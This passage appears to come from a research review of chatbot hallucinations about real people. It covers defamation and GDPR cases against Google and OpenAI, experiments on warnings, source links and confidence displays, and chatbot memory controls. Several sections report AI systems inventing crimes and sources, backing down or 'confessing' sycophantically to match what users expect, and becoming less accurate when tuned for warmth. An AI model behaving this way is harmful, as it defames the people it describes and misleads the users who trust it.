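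Most of the other rulings are closer to Munich's. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a Hamburg decision of September 2025, which applied personality rights to a claim a chatbot had made up, and a Hamm decision of May 2026, which reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could settle some of these disagreements.

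The German case most like Tom's question about Roe came before the Aachen Regional Court in September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a lawyer's account, describes a doctor and professor who had left his post at a university hospital that summer. In August, a colleague told him what came up when his name was googled with the German word for suspension from duties. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than the overviews, stated that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of this had happened to another former professor.

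The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. The court then banned the statements in an interim order. It treated them as claims of fact because evidence could show whether someone had a conviction. It followed the Munich court in holding Google responsible for what its AI wrote.

One part of the Aachen court's reasoning is doubtful. It held that Google could easily have checked the statements by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have concluded that the statements were false. But chatbots tend to back down when users object, whether or not the users are right. A man with a real criminal conviction might have got the same retraction by denying it firmly enough. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court recommended, is a much better check.

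### Starbuck v. Google

The court in the American case with the most alleged falsehoods has not yet addressed what readers believed. Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs that its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several accused him of sexual assault, including the rape of a minor. Four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others attributed to him a criminal record, a nonexistent ex-wife, or a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck says that the AI invented all of these claims and sources for them. Google has not argued that any of the 22 is true.

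Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. The decision therefore doesn't establish that the outputs harmed Starbuck or that anyone believed them.

According to the complaint, two people came to Starbuck about such claims in 2025. A woman asked him whether the assault allegations that a Google tool had mentioned were true. Someone else said they believed, based on another Google answer, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. Starbuck has not named either person or given exact dates. Adams observed that both had sought confirmation from him, which suggested that they had not dismissed the claims at once. If the account is accurate, the woman checked with Starbuck, as a careful reader should, but the accusation had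 still affected how she saw him, at least until he answered.

The complaint also alleges that Google's AI gave false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the chatbot itself. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a program which, by his own account, constantly lied about him. Adams accepted the figure for now because it was possible that the AI tracks its users, had counted correctly and had not been manipulated into giving the number. Adams did not need to find this likely. It is unlikely, because a chatbot does not normally have access to a count of its conversations with other people, and an exact number with no source is typical of a hallucination.

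Starbuck relies on a second statement of this kind, in which the AI "admitted" that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Google says the AI was responding to manipulative prompts. A sycophantic model could easily make such a confession to a user who expected one, so the statement is poor evidence of how Google designed it. Adams still let it stand as an allegation that the parties can investigate. Starbuck also has evidence to pursue besides the chatbot's unsupported statements about itself. He had complained to Google publicly in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received two letters from him shortly before the first of the 22 outputs.

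Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he had received, and that the Delaware court had no such evidence. Delaware law also differs in that a claimant must show that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that the third party believed it. A claim in Delaware would therefore not automatically fail because the reader was as sceptical as Riehl.

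The complaint did not mention disclaimers, and Google did not supply a record of what its users had seen. Adams declined to assume what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about Starbuck had received them. The opinion leaves their effect for later, along with whether a reasonable reader would have believed the outputs, who received those outputs and whether anyone at Google acted with actual malice. Adams also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, which Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion.

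### True details around a false accusation

In March 2025, noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

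The true details could make the accusation more convincing to a reader who knew Holmen. Ward makes a similar argument about simulations of the dead. A chatbot with memory could often mix true details with false claims in this way, since it stores correct details about the user and the people around them.

Defamation law would have been a poor fit for an answer that only Holmen had seen, because it requires publication to someone else. The noyb complaint relies instead on the GDPR, which also applies in Norway and requires companies to keep personal data accurate. A false answer breaks that rule whether or not a reasonable reader would believe it. The Munich publishers could not use the same law because it protects people, not companies.

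The group asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust its model. ChatGPT had since begun to search the web for information about people, and the group acknowledged that it no longer called Holmen a murderer. But the group argued that the false data might remain inside the model. It is unclear whether the authority has reached a decision.

### A long-term user of a friendly chatbot

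Neither the Munich judgment nor the *Starbuck* opinion mentions a chatbot's memory or persona, and none of the three grounds in *Walters* involved either. The analysis below is therefore not settled law. Suppose Tom's chatbot tells him that an employer once dismissed Roe for theft, and Roe sues in a court that applies Cason's reasoning. The table compares Tom's position with Riehl's.

| | Riehl | Tom |
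|---|---|---|
| Experience of errors | Had seen ChatGPT invent answers | Months of use, but probably no feedback on its statements about Roe |
| Warnings | Several, including some about this particular request | Perhaps one general notice that he has seen hundreds of times |
| Signs of what the chatbot knew | It told him that it could not open the link and lacked information about the period | It correctly names his shop, his shift and the week when cash went missing |
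| Means of checking | A real legal complaint | A former employer who may refuse to discuss Roe |
| Earlier opinion | Thought the claim looked suspicious | Already suspected Roe |

Most of these differences make it more reasonable for Tom to take the statement as fact. Riehl's chatbot told him it lacked the relevant information, whereas Tom's seems well informed about his workplace because it recalls details he once gave it. The experiment by Jones and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that months of use without feedback would make Tom as wary as Riehl. Experiments on warnings can help to answer the separate question of how a warning would affect such a user.

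The chatbot's maker could argue that a long-term user has had more chances to see mistakes, and that one who knows the chatbot keeps notes ought to recognise his own suspicion when the chatbot repeats it. The maker could also argue that Tom thought badly of Roe before he asked, so the answer did little further damage to Roe's reputation with him. This second argument would be weaker if the chatbot had turned Tom's suspicion about petty cash into the new and more serious claim that Roe was dismissed for theft.

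Friendliness probably matters less to the legal test than memory does. A persona can change the meaning of a statement if it signals that the chatbot is joking, as the form of the *Hustler* advertisement did, but a warm tone doesn't signal this. Experiments have also not consistently shown that warmth makes people more likely to believe a chatbot, so a lawyer would struggle to prove that emojis make a reasonable reader more trusting. Advertising the chatbot as a companion who really knows its users might be better evidence of how the maker expected them to read the chatbot's answers.

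The result could also depend on which imaginary reader a court chooses. Cason's reader knew what Riehl knew, so a similar reader for Tom might know about his months of conversation. The Munich court asked how an unprejudiced and sensible audience would understand the words, given the surrounding circumstances that audience could recognise. Tom is prejudiced about Roe, but he is the answer's only audience and the earlier conversations are part of its context, so a German court would have to decide how much of his history the imaginary reader should know.

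An answer that only hints at theft would be harder to challenge. Tom's chatbot might write, for example, that there have been concerns about Roe and missing money. The Munich court held that it could ban an implied claim only if the claim was factual and readers could not avoid inferring it. It refused to ban one statement about the publishers because the statement did not appear in either overview and was at most an opinion that readers might form for themselves. A sentence that reports "concerns" without saying they came from Tom could mislead him badly and still not meet the court's test for a ban.

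The test gives even less protection in two other cases. If a chatbot makes a false statement about Tom only to Tom, it has not published the statement to a third party, which defamation requires. In American and English law, nobody can sue for defamation of the dead, so a family cannot bring that claim over words that a simulation invents for a dead grandmother.

Memory would also make it harder for Roe to find out what the chatbot had told Tom. The Aachen doctor could repeat his colleague's search and save the result, but if Roe typed his own name into the same chatbot, he might get a harmless answer, because the accusation depends on notes stored in Tom's account. Inforrm points out that variation between users already makes it hard to establish how many people have seen a false statement. Two people came to Starbuck, but Roe would have to rely on Tom to tell him, or on a court to order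 the release of Tom's conversations, and he would first need some reason to suspect that they were about him.

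## Safeguards attached to the answer: warnings, sources, checks and stated uncertainty

Chatbot makers can help users judge an answer by adding safeguards such as a warning, a link to a source, a button that checks the answer or an estimate of how likely it is to be right. In experiments, general warnings have done little. Checks lowered belief in false answers among the people who used them, but readers of AI search summaries almost never open the sources. Marking answers as high-confidence made both right and wrong ones seem more accurate.

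### A checking button beside a false answer

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested a conversational manner together with a warning and two kinds of check. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers randomly varied how conversational the assistant was. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes the four options that they compared:

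- no check
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that participants could press to see whether evidence supported the answer
- a button that participants had to press before they could continue

Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. The icon alone did not make them more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the option pressed it.

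The journal abstract and McVerry's account give the direction of these effects but not their size. If participants were split evenly, each of the four groups had about 120 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.36 standard deviations and a lower chance for smaller differences, so the icon may have had a small effect that the experiment did not detect.

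It is also unclear why the conversational style worked. According to the journal abstract, it made people less likely to apply the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, Liao and Sundar attributed the effect to social presence. Both may play a part, since a chatbot that feels like company probably also seems less mechanical.

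Every answer in the experiment was false, so the drop in trust could mean either that the checking button helped people tell right answers from wrong ones or that it made them doubt everything.

### Why people who click may differ

People who already doubt an answer have more reason to press an optional button that checks it. Suppose that people without the button rate a false answer 4 out of 7 for credibility. In a second group, which has the button, the half who press it rate the answer 3 and the half who ignore it rate it 5, so the group's average is still 4. In this invented case, the button has changed nobody's mind, and the people who pressed it were already more sceptical.

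When a check is required, doubters and believers all press the button, so researchers can compare the whole group with the group that had no check. If the required group averaged 3.4, the check would have lowered credibility by 0.6 points. The published summaries of Liao and Sundar's experiment do not separate optional from required buttons, so some of the fall in trust may come from the kind of person who chose to click. However, people may press a required button without reading the result, as many do with cookie notices.

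Researchers can also get a fair estimate from the group with the optional button if they compare everyone in it, including those who didn't click, with the group that had no button. Dividing the difference between the two groups by the share who clicked gives the effect on clickers, provided that the button had no effect on people who ignored it.

### A thousand statements

In another invented example, a chatbot makes 1,000 statements about people, of which 50 are false, and a different user reads each one. Half of the users check. When the statement is false, 80% of checks reveal the error. Users who don't check believe what they read. They therefore check 25 of the false statements and catch 20, which leaves 30 that they accept:

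false statements accepted = 50 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 30

If everyone checked, the total would fall to 10. If the same half of users checked perfectly, it would fall only to 25.

Checking can also lead users to reject true statements. They check 475 of the 950 true ones, and if they wrongly reject 5% of those, that is about 24 true statements rejected, more than the 20 false ones they catch. This could easily happen with statements about private individuals, because a user who searches for a true fact about a neighbour and finds nothing may conclude that the chatbot made it up.

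An 80% success rate is also optimistic for checks on statements about private individuals. Tom, for instance, has no public record to consult about his colleague Roe. If only one check in ten revealed the error, users would still accept between 47 and 48 of the 50 statements.

### Warnings

A general warning is the same beside true and false statements, so it can't help users tell which are true. At best, it persuades more users to check. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues tested whether a disclaimer has this effect. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and varied the disclaimer, the cited sources, the topic and whether the answer was true.

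In one experiment, neither disclaimers nor cited sources made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Participants were more likely to do so when they already doubted the answer. Highly credible sources made them less likely to check, even if they did not particularly trust those sources. A respected newspaper's name beside a claim about a politician could therefore discourage readers from checking whether the newspaper printed it. The experiment measured participants' intention to check an answer, and actually checking one takes more effort.

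Degachi and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2024 study by Metzger and colleagues, in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limitations did not change how much people trusted it, but the assertiveness of its style did. Even if warnings don't make users more careful, they can protect companies in court. OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim.

### What a link can establish about a person

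Provenance is a record, shown to the user, of where a statement came from. Unlike a general warning, it differs from one statement to the next. A link to a court's website can show that the court convicted someone with a particular name on a particular date, while a link to a newspaper shows only that the newspaper reported the conviction. No link can show that Roe has never stolen anything; at most, it can show that a search of certain records found nothing.

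Chatbots often refer to sources without linking to them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message, from conversations that ended by October 2025. Among exchanges where the user responded to something checkable, 31.9% of answers invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved records may lack some links that users saw. Even so, phrases such as "according to official records" are common, and they can make a claim about someone sound documented even when the answer gives no link to check.

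Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. The records contain only what people typed to the chatbot, so they can't be used to tell whether people looked elsewhere.

A chatbot may invent the sources it names. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Biswas and Lin cite, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had made up. Users can quickly catch this kind of error by opening the link or searching for the case.

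It takes longer to discover that a real page does not support the statement. In the Munich case, Google's AI listed a law firm's warning as its leading source, but the warning did not mention the publishers. Researchers can also cite sources that do not support their statements. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites Metzger and colleagues as showing that disclaimers can reduce excessive trust, while Degachi and colleagues say the disclaimers Metzger and colleagues tested had no effect on trust. If both papers are citing the same study, as seems likely, at least one has described it wrongly.

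A source can also be real and accurate but about somebody else. Suppose that 40 men in the country are called Daniel Roe, and a local newspaper reports that one of them has been convicted of theft. From the name alone, the chance that the convicted man is Tom's colleague is 1 in 40. If the report gives an age that fits ten of the men, including the colleague, the chance rises to 1 in 10. Tom would need a home town, an employer or a photograph to be sure. Opening the link could make his mistake worse, because he already suspects Roe and would see the name in a genuine news report.

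The way a user asks may affect the answer too. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), an audit, puts each claim to chatbots in two ways, as a fact-checker would and as someone who believes the claim would. It cites earlier research in which questions with a false premise made AI systems more likely to accept misinformation. If Tom asks why an employer dismissed Roe, his question assumes that the dismissal happened.

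### How often users open sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. Users clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

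These comparisons do not prove that the summaries kept people from clicking. Google produced summaries more often for long searches and questions, and a short answer may be more likely to satisfy people making those searches. The researchers also had to repeat the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, and they counted only the first three links in each. The 1% may therefore be slightly too low, but most summaries would go unchecked even if people clicked several times as often. In the thousand-statement example, if 1% of readers checked instead of half, readers would accept 49.6 of the 50 false statements on average.

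People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some but not all of the time. Reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods they reported. These self-reports could still be accurate, since someone who opens one source in a hundred can honestly say that they sometimes check. Of the respondents, 39% said that important subjects prompted them to double-check, and an accusation against a colleague might count as one.

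Sources can affect belief even when nobody opens them. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the chatbot's responses more credible. People who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the chatbot, although some still accepted wrong answers. As with the optional button, those who chose to verify may have been more careful to begin with.

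### Hedges, percentages and highlighted words

A chatbot's answer can show uncertainty in words, as a number or by marking the doubtful parts. Kim and colleagues tested hedged wording in a 2024 experiment on medical questions. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Yazan and colleagues add that participants who searched the web agreed less blindly and answered more accurately. Overall, people with the AI were still less accurate than people without it.

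Warren and colleagues later showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a medicine. Some saw a label reading high or low confidence, some a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, and some source icons with confident or doubtful wording. The researchers varied the displayed confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so it gave no information about accuracy.

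Participants rated answers marked high-confidence slightly more accurate than those marked low-confidence (3.77 versus 3.62 on a five-point scale), even though the marks were meaningless. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the marks affected perceived accuracy about as much as actual correctness did. The effect of the marks did not differ detectably between right and wrong answers. The effects of the marks and of correctness were both small, and the different confidence displays often had no detectable advantage over showing none.

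The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong, and the type of display no longer mattered. Trust fell more after a confident mistake than after a hesitant one. But these drops in trust depend on someone revealing the truth, which rarely happens with statements about private people.

Users disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise than words. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight people, participants took a confidence figure to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was right, or how closely it followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If Tom read "85% confident" beside a claim about Roe in this way, he would be less likely to check the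 claim, even though the figure was meant to prompt him to.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people's confidence in their own decisions. The AI's stated certainty had a larger effect on that confidence than the correctness of its advice did (effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared, were .12 and .03). In both experiments, people could see how confident the AI was but had to judge for themselves whether it was right.

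Villavicencio and colleagues compared uncertainty displays with different levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each, and the AI was right on four. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. A third saw the answer with its uncertain words highlighted in red, and the last saw no uncertainty display. The table shows how often participants agreed with the AI and how often they chose the right answer.

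| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting increased agreement by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Perhaps marking a few words in red made the rest of the answer look reliable, though the researchers did not test this.

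The highlights may also have marked the wrong thing. Language models produce words in pieces, called tokens, and assign each a probability. The researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities for each word, which is equivalent to

word uncertainty = 1 − (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A word made of three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.36^(1/3), or about 29%. This measures how predictable the word is, not whether the statement is true. If Tom's chatbot had stored a note about his suspicion, words such as "theft" would probably become more predictable, and the accusation would appear less red.

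The diagram of reasoning steps had a different drawback. Participants who saw it clicked on fewer links than those with no display (0.32 against 0.56) and made fewer web searches. The paper presents these figures as probabilities, but one interval for link clicks runs above 100%, so they may be average numbers of clicks. The researchers suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer instead of looking elsewhere, which would help only if the scores in the diagram were reliable.

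### When stated confidence helps

In the thousand-statement example, much depends on the quality of the display. Suppose a chatbot marks some statements as 60% likely to be right and the rest as 99% likely. Users check only those marked 60%, and their checks still catch 80% of errors.

| Display | Statements marked 60% | False statements among them | False statements caught | False statements accepted |
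|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; half of users check | – | – | 20 | 30 |
| Calibrated | 100 | 40 | 32 | 18 |
| Marks placed at random | 100 | 5 | 4 | 46 |
| Overconfident; 99% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With the calibrated display, 60 of the 100 doubtful statements are true, as are 890 of the other 900, so both displayed percentages are accurate. Users make 100 checks instead of 500 and accept fewer false statements. With random marks, 95% of the statements in each group are true, so most of the users' checks are of true statements. They accept 46 false statements, compared with 30 without a display, because they stop checking anything marked 99%.

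Even perfectly calibrated confidence figures may not help users find errors. If 50 of 1,000 statements were false, a chatbot that put 95% beside every statement would be perfectly calibrated, but users wouldn't know which 50 to check. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. That figure would be about right for these 1,000 statements but far too high for a set in which 40% were false. Newer models may do better, but a company would find this hard to test for statements about private people, because it would need many such statements that it already knew to be true or false.

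People may also fail to act on a calibrated number. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) found that calibrating a machine-learning model's scores was not enough to make people's decisions follow its predictions. Decisions followed the predictions more closely when the researchers also adjusted the scores using prospect theory, which describes how people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. The adjustment did not change how much people said they trusted the model.

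A score adjusted to have the right effect on a typical user's decision may no longer be the true probability. A user who took it literally would then believe a figure that the chatbot's maker knew to be wrong, and might pass it on to Roe's manager.

### The same safeguards on a warm chatbot

Liao and Sundar's experiment is the closest test of whether these safeguards work with a warm persona, because it varied both the assistant's style and the safeguard. They conclude that acting on a check reduces the effect of the conversational style. But the published summaries do not show whether checking lowered belief as much with the more conversational assistant as with the less conversational one. A conversational style is also not quite the same as warmth, and participants had only one exchange with the assistant.

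There is some reason to think that source links and optional checks would still work when a chatbot is warm or friendly. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth did not predict how often participants checked, and Degachi and colleagues' friendly persona led people to load source pages more often. General warnings have little effect to begin with, so a friendly persona could not weaken them much.

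The effect of uncertainty displays is harder to predict, since none of these experiments combined one with a warm persona. A percentage below the answer can stay the same whatever the chatbot's manner, but a hedge is part of the wording, so a chatbot with a reassuring persona might soften or omit it. If the hedge remained, users might take a friendly "I'm not sure" as modesty, or they might think the chatbot more honest and find its other statements more believable.

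A warm persona can also increase the number of errors that safeguards need to catch. Warmth training raised error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. If the invented chatbot's error rate rose by that much, it would make 124 false statements instead of 50, and users who checked as often as before would accept about 74 of them. About 95% of users would have to check to bring the number accepted back to 30.

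## Safeguards over memory and persona

Before asking a chatbot anything, users can also change what it remembers and how it speaks. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offered such controls in late 2026, and researchers have proposed others, such as storing who made each claim. Most tests of these measures concern privacy. A few fixes have made models more accurate, but no published test appears to show whether any of them changes what users believe.

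### What users can change

According to Anthropic, Claude users can open a list of topics, read what Claude has stored under each one, and edit or delete it. ChatGPT users see either a summary of what ChatGPT remembers or an older list of separate saved memories, and they can correct either one. OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a similar summary that Gemini users can view, edit and delete.

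ChatGPT users can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a piece of information without deleting its source. If Tom selected this for his suspicion about his colleague Roe, ChatGPT might stop mentioning the missing petty cash. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether the suspicion could still influence an answer. If it could, Tom would no longer see the references that showed him the answer was based on his own suspicion.

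Users can turn memory off entirely or for a single conversation. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Anthropic says Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it. Claude users can also turn memory off for an ordinary chat, but Claude can still find that chat when it searches past conversations, so Tom's suspicion could come back. Some Gemini users can turn personalisation off partway through a chat, but Google says Gemini can still use the earlier part.

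ChatGPT and Claude can keep a separate memory for each project, or group of related chats. OpenAI offers a project-only setting that stops those chats from drawing on conversations outside the project. In *ChatGPT release notes*, the software developer Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that nothing carries over from the project into other chats, and says he had wanted this kind of control over which old conversations the chatbot considers. Claude can use a project's memory in outside chats unless the user changes a setting. Few people organise their complaints in advance, but if Tom had kept his complaints about work in a project closed off from other chats, he could have asked about Roe elsewhere without them influencing the answer.

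### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting a conversation does not always delete what the chatbot learned from it.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory from a deleted chat | A separate saved memory remains | Gemini should stop using information from that chat | Memory entries remain |
| What else the user may need to delete | The saved memory and any copies in files or connected apps | Copies in connected apps | The memory entry |
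| How long temporary chats last | Up to 30 days | 72 hours | 30 days by default |

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI must keep it for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from the account. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the original. These retained copies matter for privacy, but they shouldn't affect the next answer about Roe.

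Notes and summaries derived from chats can affect a chatbot's later answers, and how long they are kept varies. If a ChatGPT user turns off the setting that lets it refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information derived from them for deletion within 30 days. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them. Gemini deletes ordinary chats after 18 months by default, but it is unclear whether the insights drawn from them expire at the same time. Claude's memory entries also stay until the user deletes them, unless an employer has set a retention period. Under Claude's older memory system, according to Anthropic, information from a deleted conversation was removed from the summary within 24 hours.

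Deleting a conversation but keeping a note saved from it can make a chatbot's answers less accurate. Suppose Tom complains that Roe might be taking money from the till, and Claude shortens this to "Roe takes money from the till" in its notes. If Tom deletes the conversation to protect Roe's privacy, the note remains, but the only record that this was a suspicion is lost.

### Finding and correcting a bad entry

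Users can correct an entry only if they know it exists, see that it shaped an answer and judge it to be wrong:

share corrected = share who know of the entry × share of those who see its effect × share of those who judge it wrong

If each share were a half, users would correct one bad entry in eight.

The first condition often fails because ChatGPT creates most memory entries without being asked. The second is hard to meet because, according to *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026), current systems show what they have stored but not what each memory does.

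The third condition may be the hardest to meet for statements about other people. Tom believes his suspicion, so he has no reason to correct an entry that records it. Roe would correct it, but he can't open Tom's account. Google says privacy laws such as the GDPR may entitle people to have inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses corrected. It accepts requests through a form, but Roe would first have to learn what Gemini had told Tom.

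Editing an entry may not remove its effect. *InferPriv* (2026) found that replies still revealed sensitive facts about a user, such as a medical condition, when the stored text described the evidence but no longer named the condition. By analogy, deleting the word "theft" from Tom's entry would achieve little if the entry still recorded that cash went missing on Roe's shift.

Protecting privacy can also conflict with keeping records accurate. If Tom later told the chatbot that the money had turned up in another drawer, deleting that message would reduce the stored information about Roe but also remove the evidence that clears him.

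### Choosing a plainer personality

ChatGPT users can keep the default personality or choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. They can also choose more or less warmth, or leave it at the default. OpenAI says that a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, not what it can do. Earlier tests give reason to doubt that manner and content are fully separate, because some models became less accurate when they were instructed to be warm, even without retraining.

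OpenAI's example replies for different personality settings differ in content. In one example, a user says that someone read their message an hour ago without replying, and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Professional reply is that the user probably is, while the Efficient reply is that an hour's silence is too little evidence to conclude anything. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the less warm answer about preparing for a job interview recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics, but the warmer one mentions neither. These are single examples, and two answers from the same setting might also differ.

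Choosing a plainer personality setting is a sensible precaution for factual questions, but OpenAI has not published a test of whether it reduces errors. The chatbot's replies may not stay plain, because a saved memory about the user's preferred style can override the setting.

### Attribution Shield

Attribution Shield, the tool proposed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, checks a message before the user sends it. A language model reads the draft and the earlier conversation and predicts what ChatGPT would save to memory. If that information is sensitive, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal version. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a request for strategies for quitting cannabis.

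The researchers used real entries from five users to teach models to imitate ChatGPT's memory. They either fine-tuned each model on about 87 entries or put ten examples in its prompt. The best model's predictions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the real entries. Each prediction took less than half a second.

They tested the rewriting on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged the fine-tuned model's rewrite more private than the original in 94% of cases, and the prompted model's in every case. Two researchers reached similar results and also judged that ChatGPT's answer remained useful for 87% of the fine-tuned model's rewrites and 91% of the prompted model's.

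This result is encouraging but rather circular. GPT-4o wrote the example rewrites from which the tool learned, and the test also used GPT-4o to judge which version attributed less to the user, which was the goal of the rewriting. Even a perfect score on 36 messages is compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. The test did not measure whether later answers became more accurate or whether ordinary users would accept the suggestions.

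The method could still help with accuracy. If Tom had asked how an employee should report missing petty cash, without naming Roe, he would have received much the same advice and left no suspicion of Roe in the chatbot's memory. A tool that did this would need to look for unproved claims about other people as well as sensitive facts about the user. It could help little with questions that need names and history to make sense, such as whether a grandmother had forgiven her granddaughter.

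*Ghost of the past* (2024) describes a related system, MemoAnalyzer, that works on messages already sent. It infers private information from a user's messages and memories, shows how certain and how sensitive each inference is, and lets the user edit the underlying text.

### Showing which memories an answer used

Chatbots already disclose some uses of memory. ChatGPT may list sources below an answer, including past chats and saved memories, and users can mark a source as not relevant. Claude links to past chats it finds by searching. Gemini can add a "Your saved info" label, although Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label may sometimes be wrong.

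These lists can help a user recognise his own words. If Tom saw that the "concerns" about Roe came from what he had written in a chat in March, he would be less likely to count them as new evidence. But OpenAI says its list may not show everything that shaped a response, and the company leaves memory sources out of shared conversations. If Tom sent Roe's manager a link to the chat, the manager would see the concerns without the note that they came from Tom.

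A record of which memories the software retrieved doesn't show which ones changed the answer. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* proves that if a system always retrieves the same number of memories, its records cannot determine what any one of them contributed. A simple case shows why. Suppose an answer's quality is a baseline b plus the values of three retrieved memories:

b + v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = (b − 3) + (v₁ + 1) + (v₂ + 1) + (v₃ + 1)

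Both sides predict the same quality for every answer, but a memory worth −0.5 on the left is worth +0.5 on the right, so the records can't show whether the memory helped or harmed. To find out, the system would sometimes have to answer with fewer memories or none.

The effect of such a list on belief is also uncertain. Readers may treat links to their own old remarks as citations, especially if they don't open them. A label such as "you said this in March; nobody has confirmed it" should make that less likely than a bare link would.

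### Storing who said what

A memory system could save where a claim came from along with the claim itself. Tom's complaint contains an event he reported and a suspicion he drew from it, so the system should save them as separate entries.

| Field | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Petty cash went missing on Roe's shift | Roe may have taken it |
| About | The shop and Roe | Roe |
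| Said by | Tom | Tom |
| Date | 4 March | 4 March |
| Type | Reported event, unconfirmed | Suspicion |
| Chatbot's reply | Asked whether anyone had recounted the cash | Noted that missing cash has innocent explanations |

Researchers have built parts of this. *Is it my preference?* (2026) has the memory system add a source field to each entry, recording whether "user" or "owner" refers to the person the system serves or to somebody else. That would help prevent a chatbot from attributing another person's preference to Tom, but it would not show who accused Roe. The table therefore has separate fields for the speaker and the subject.

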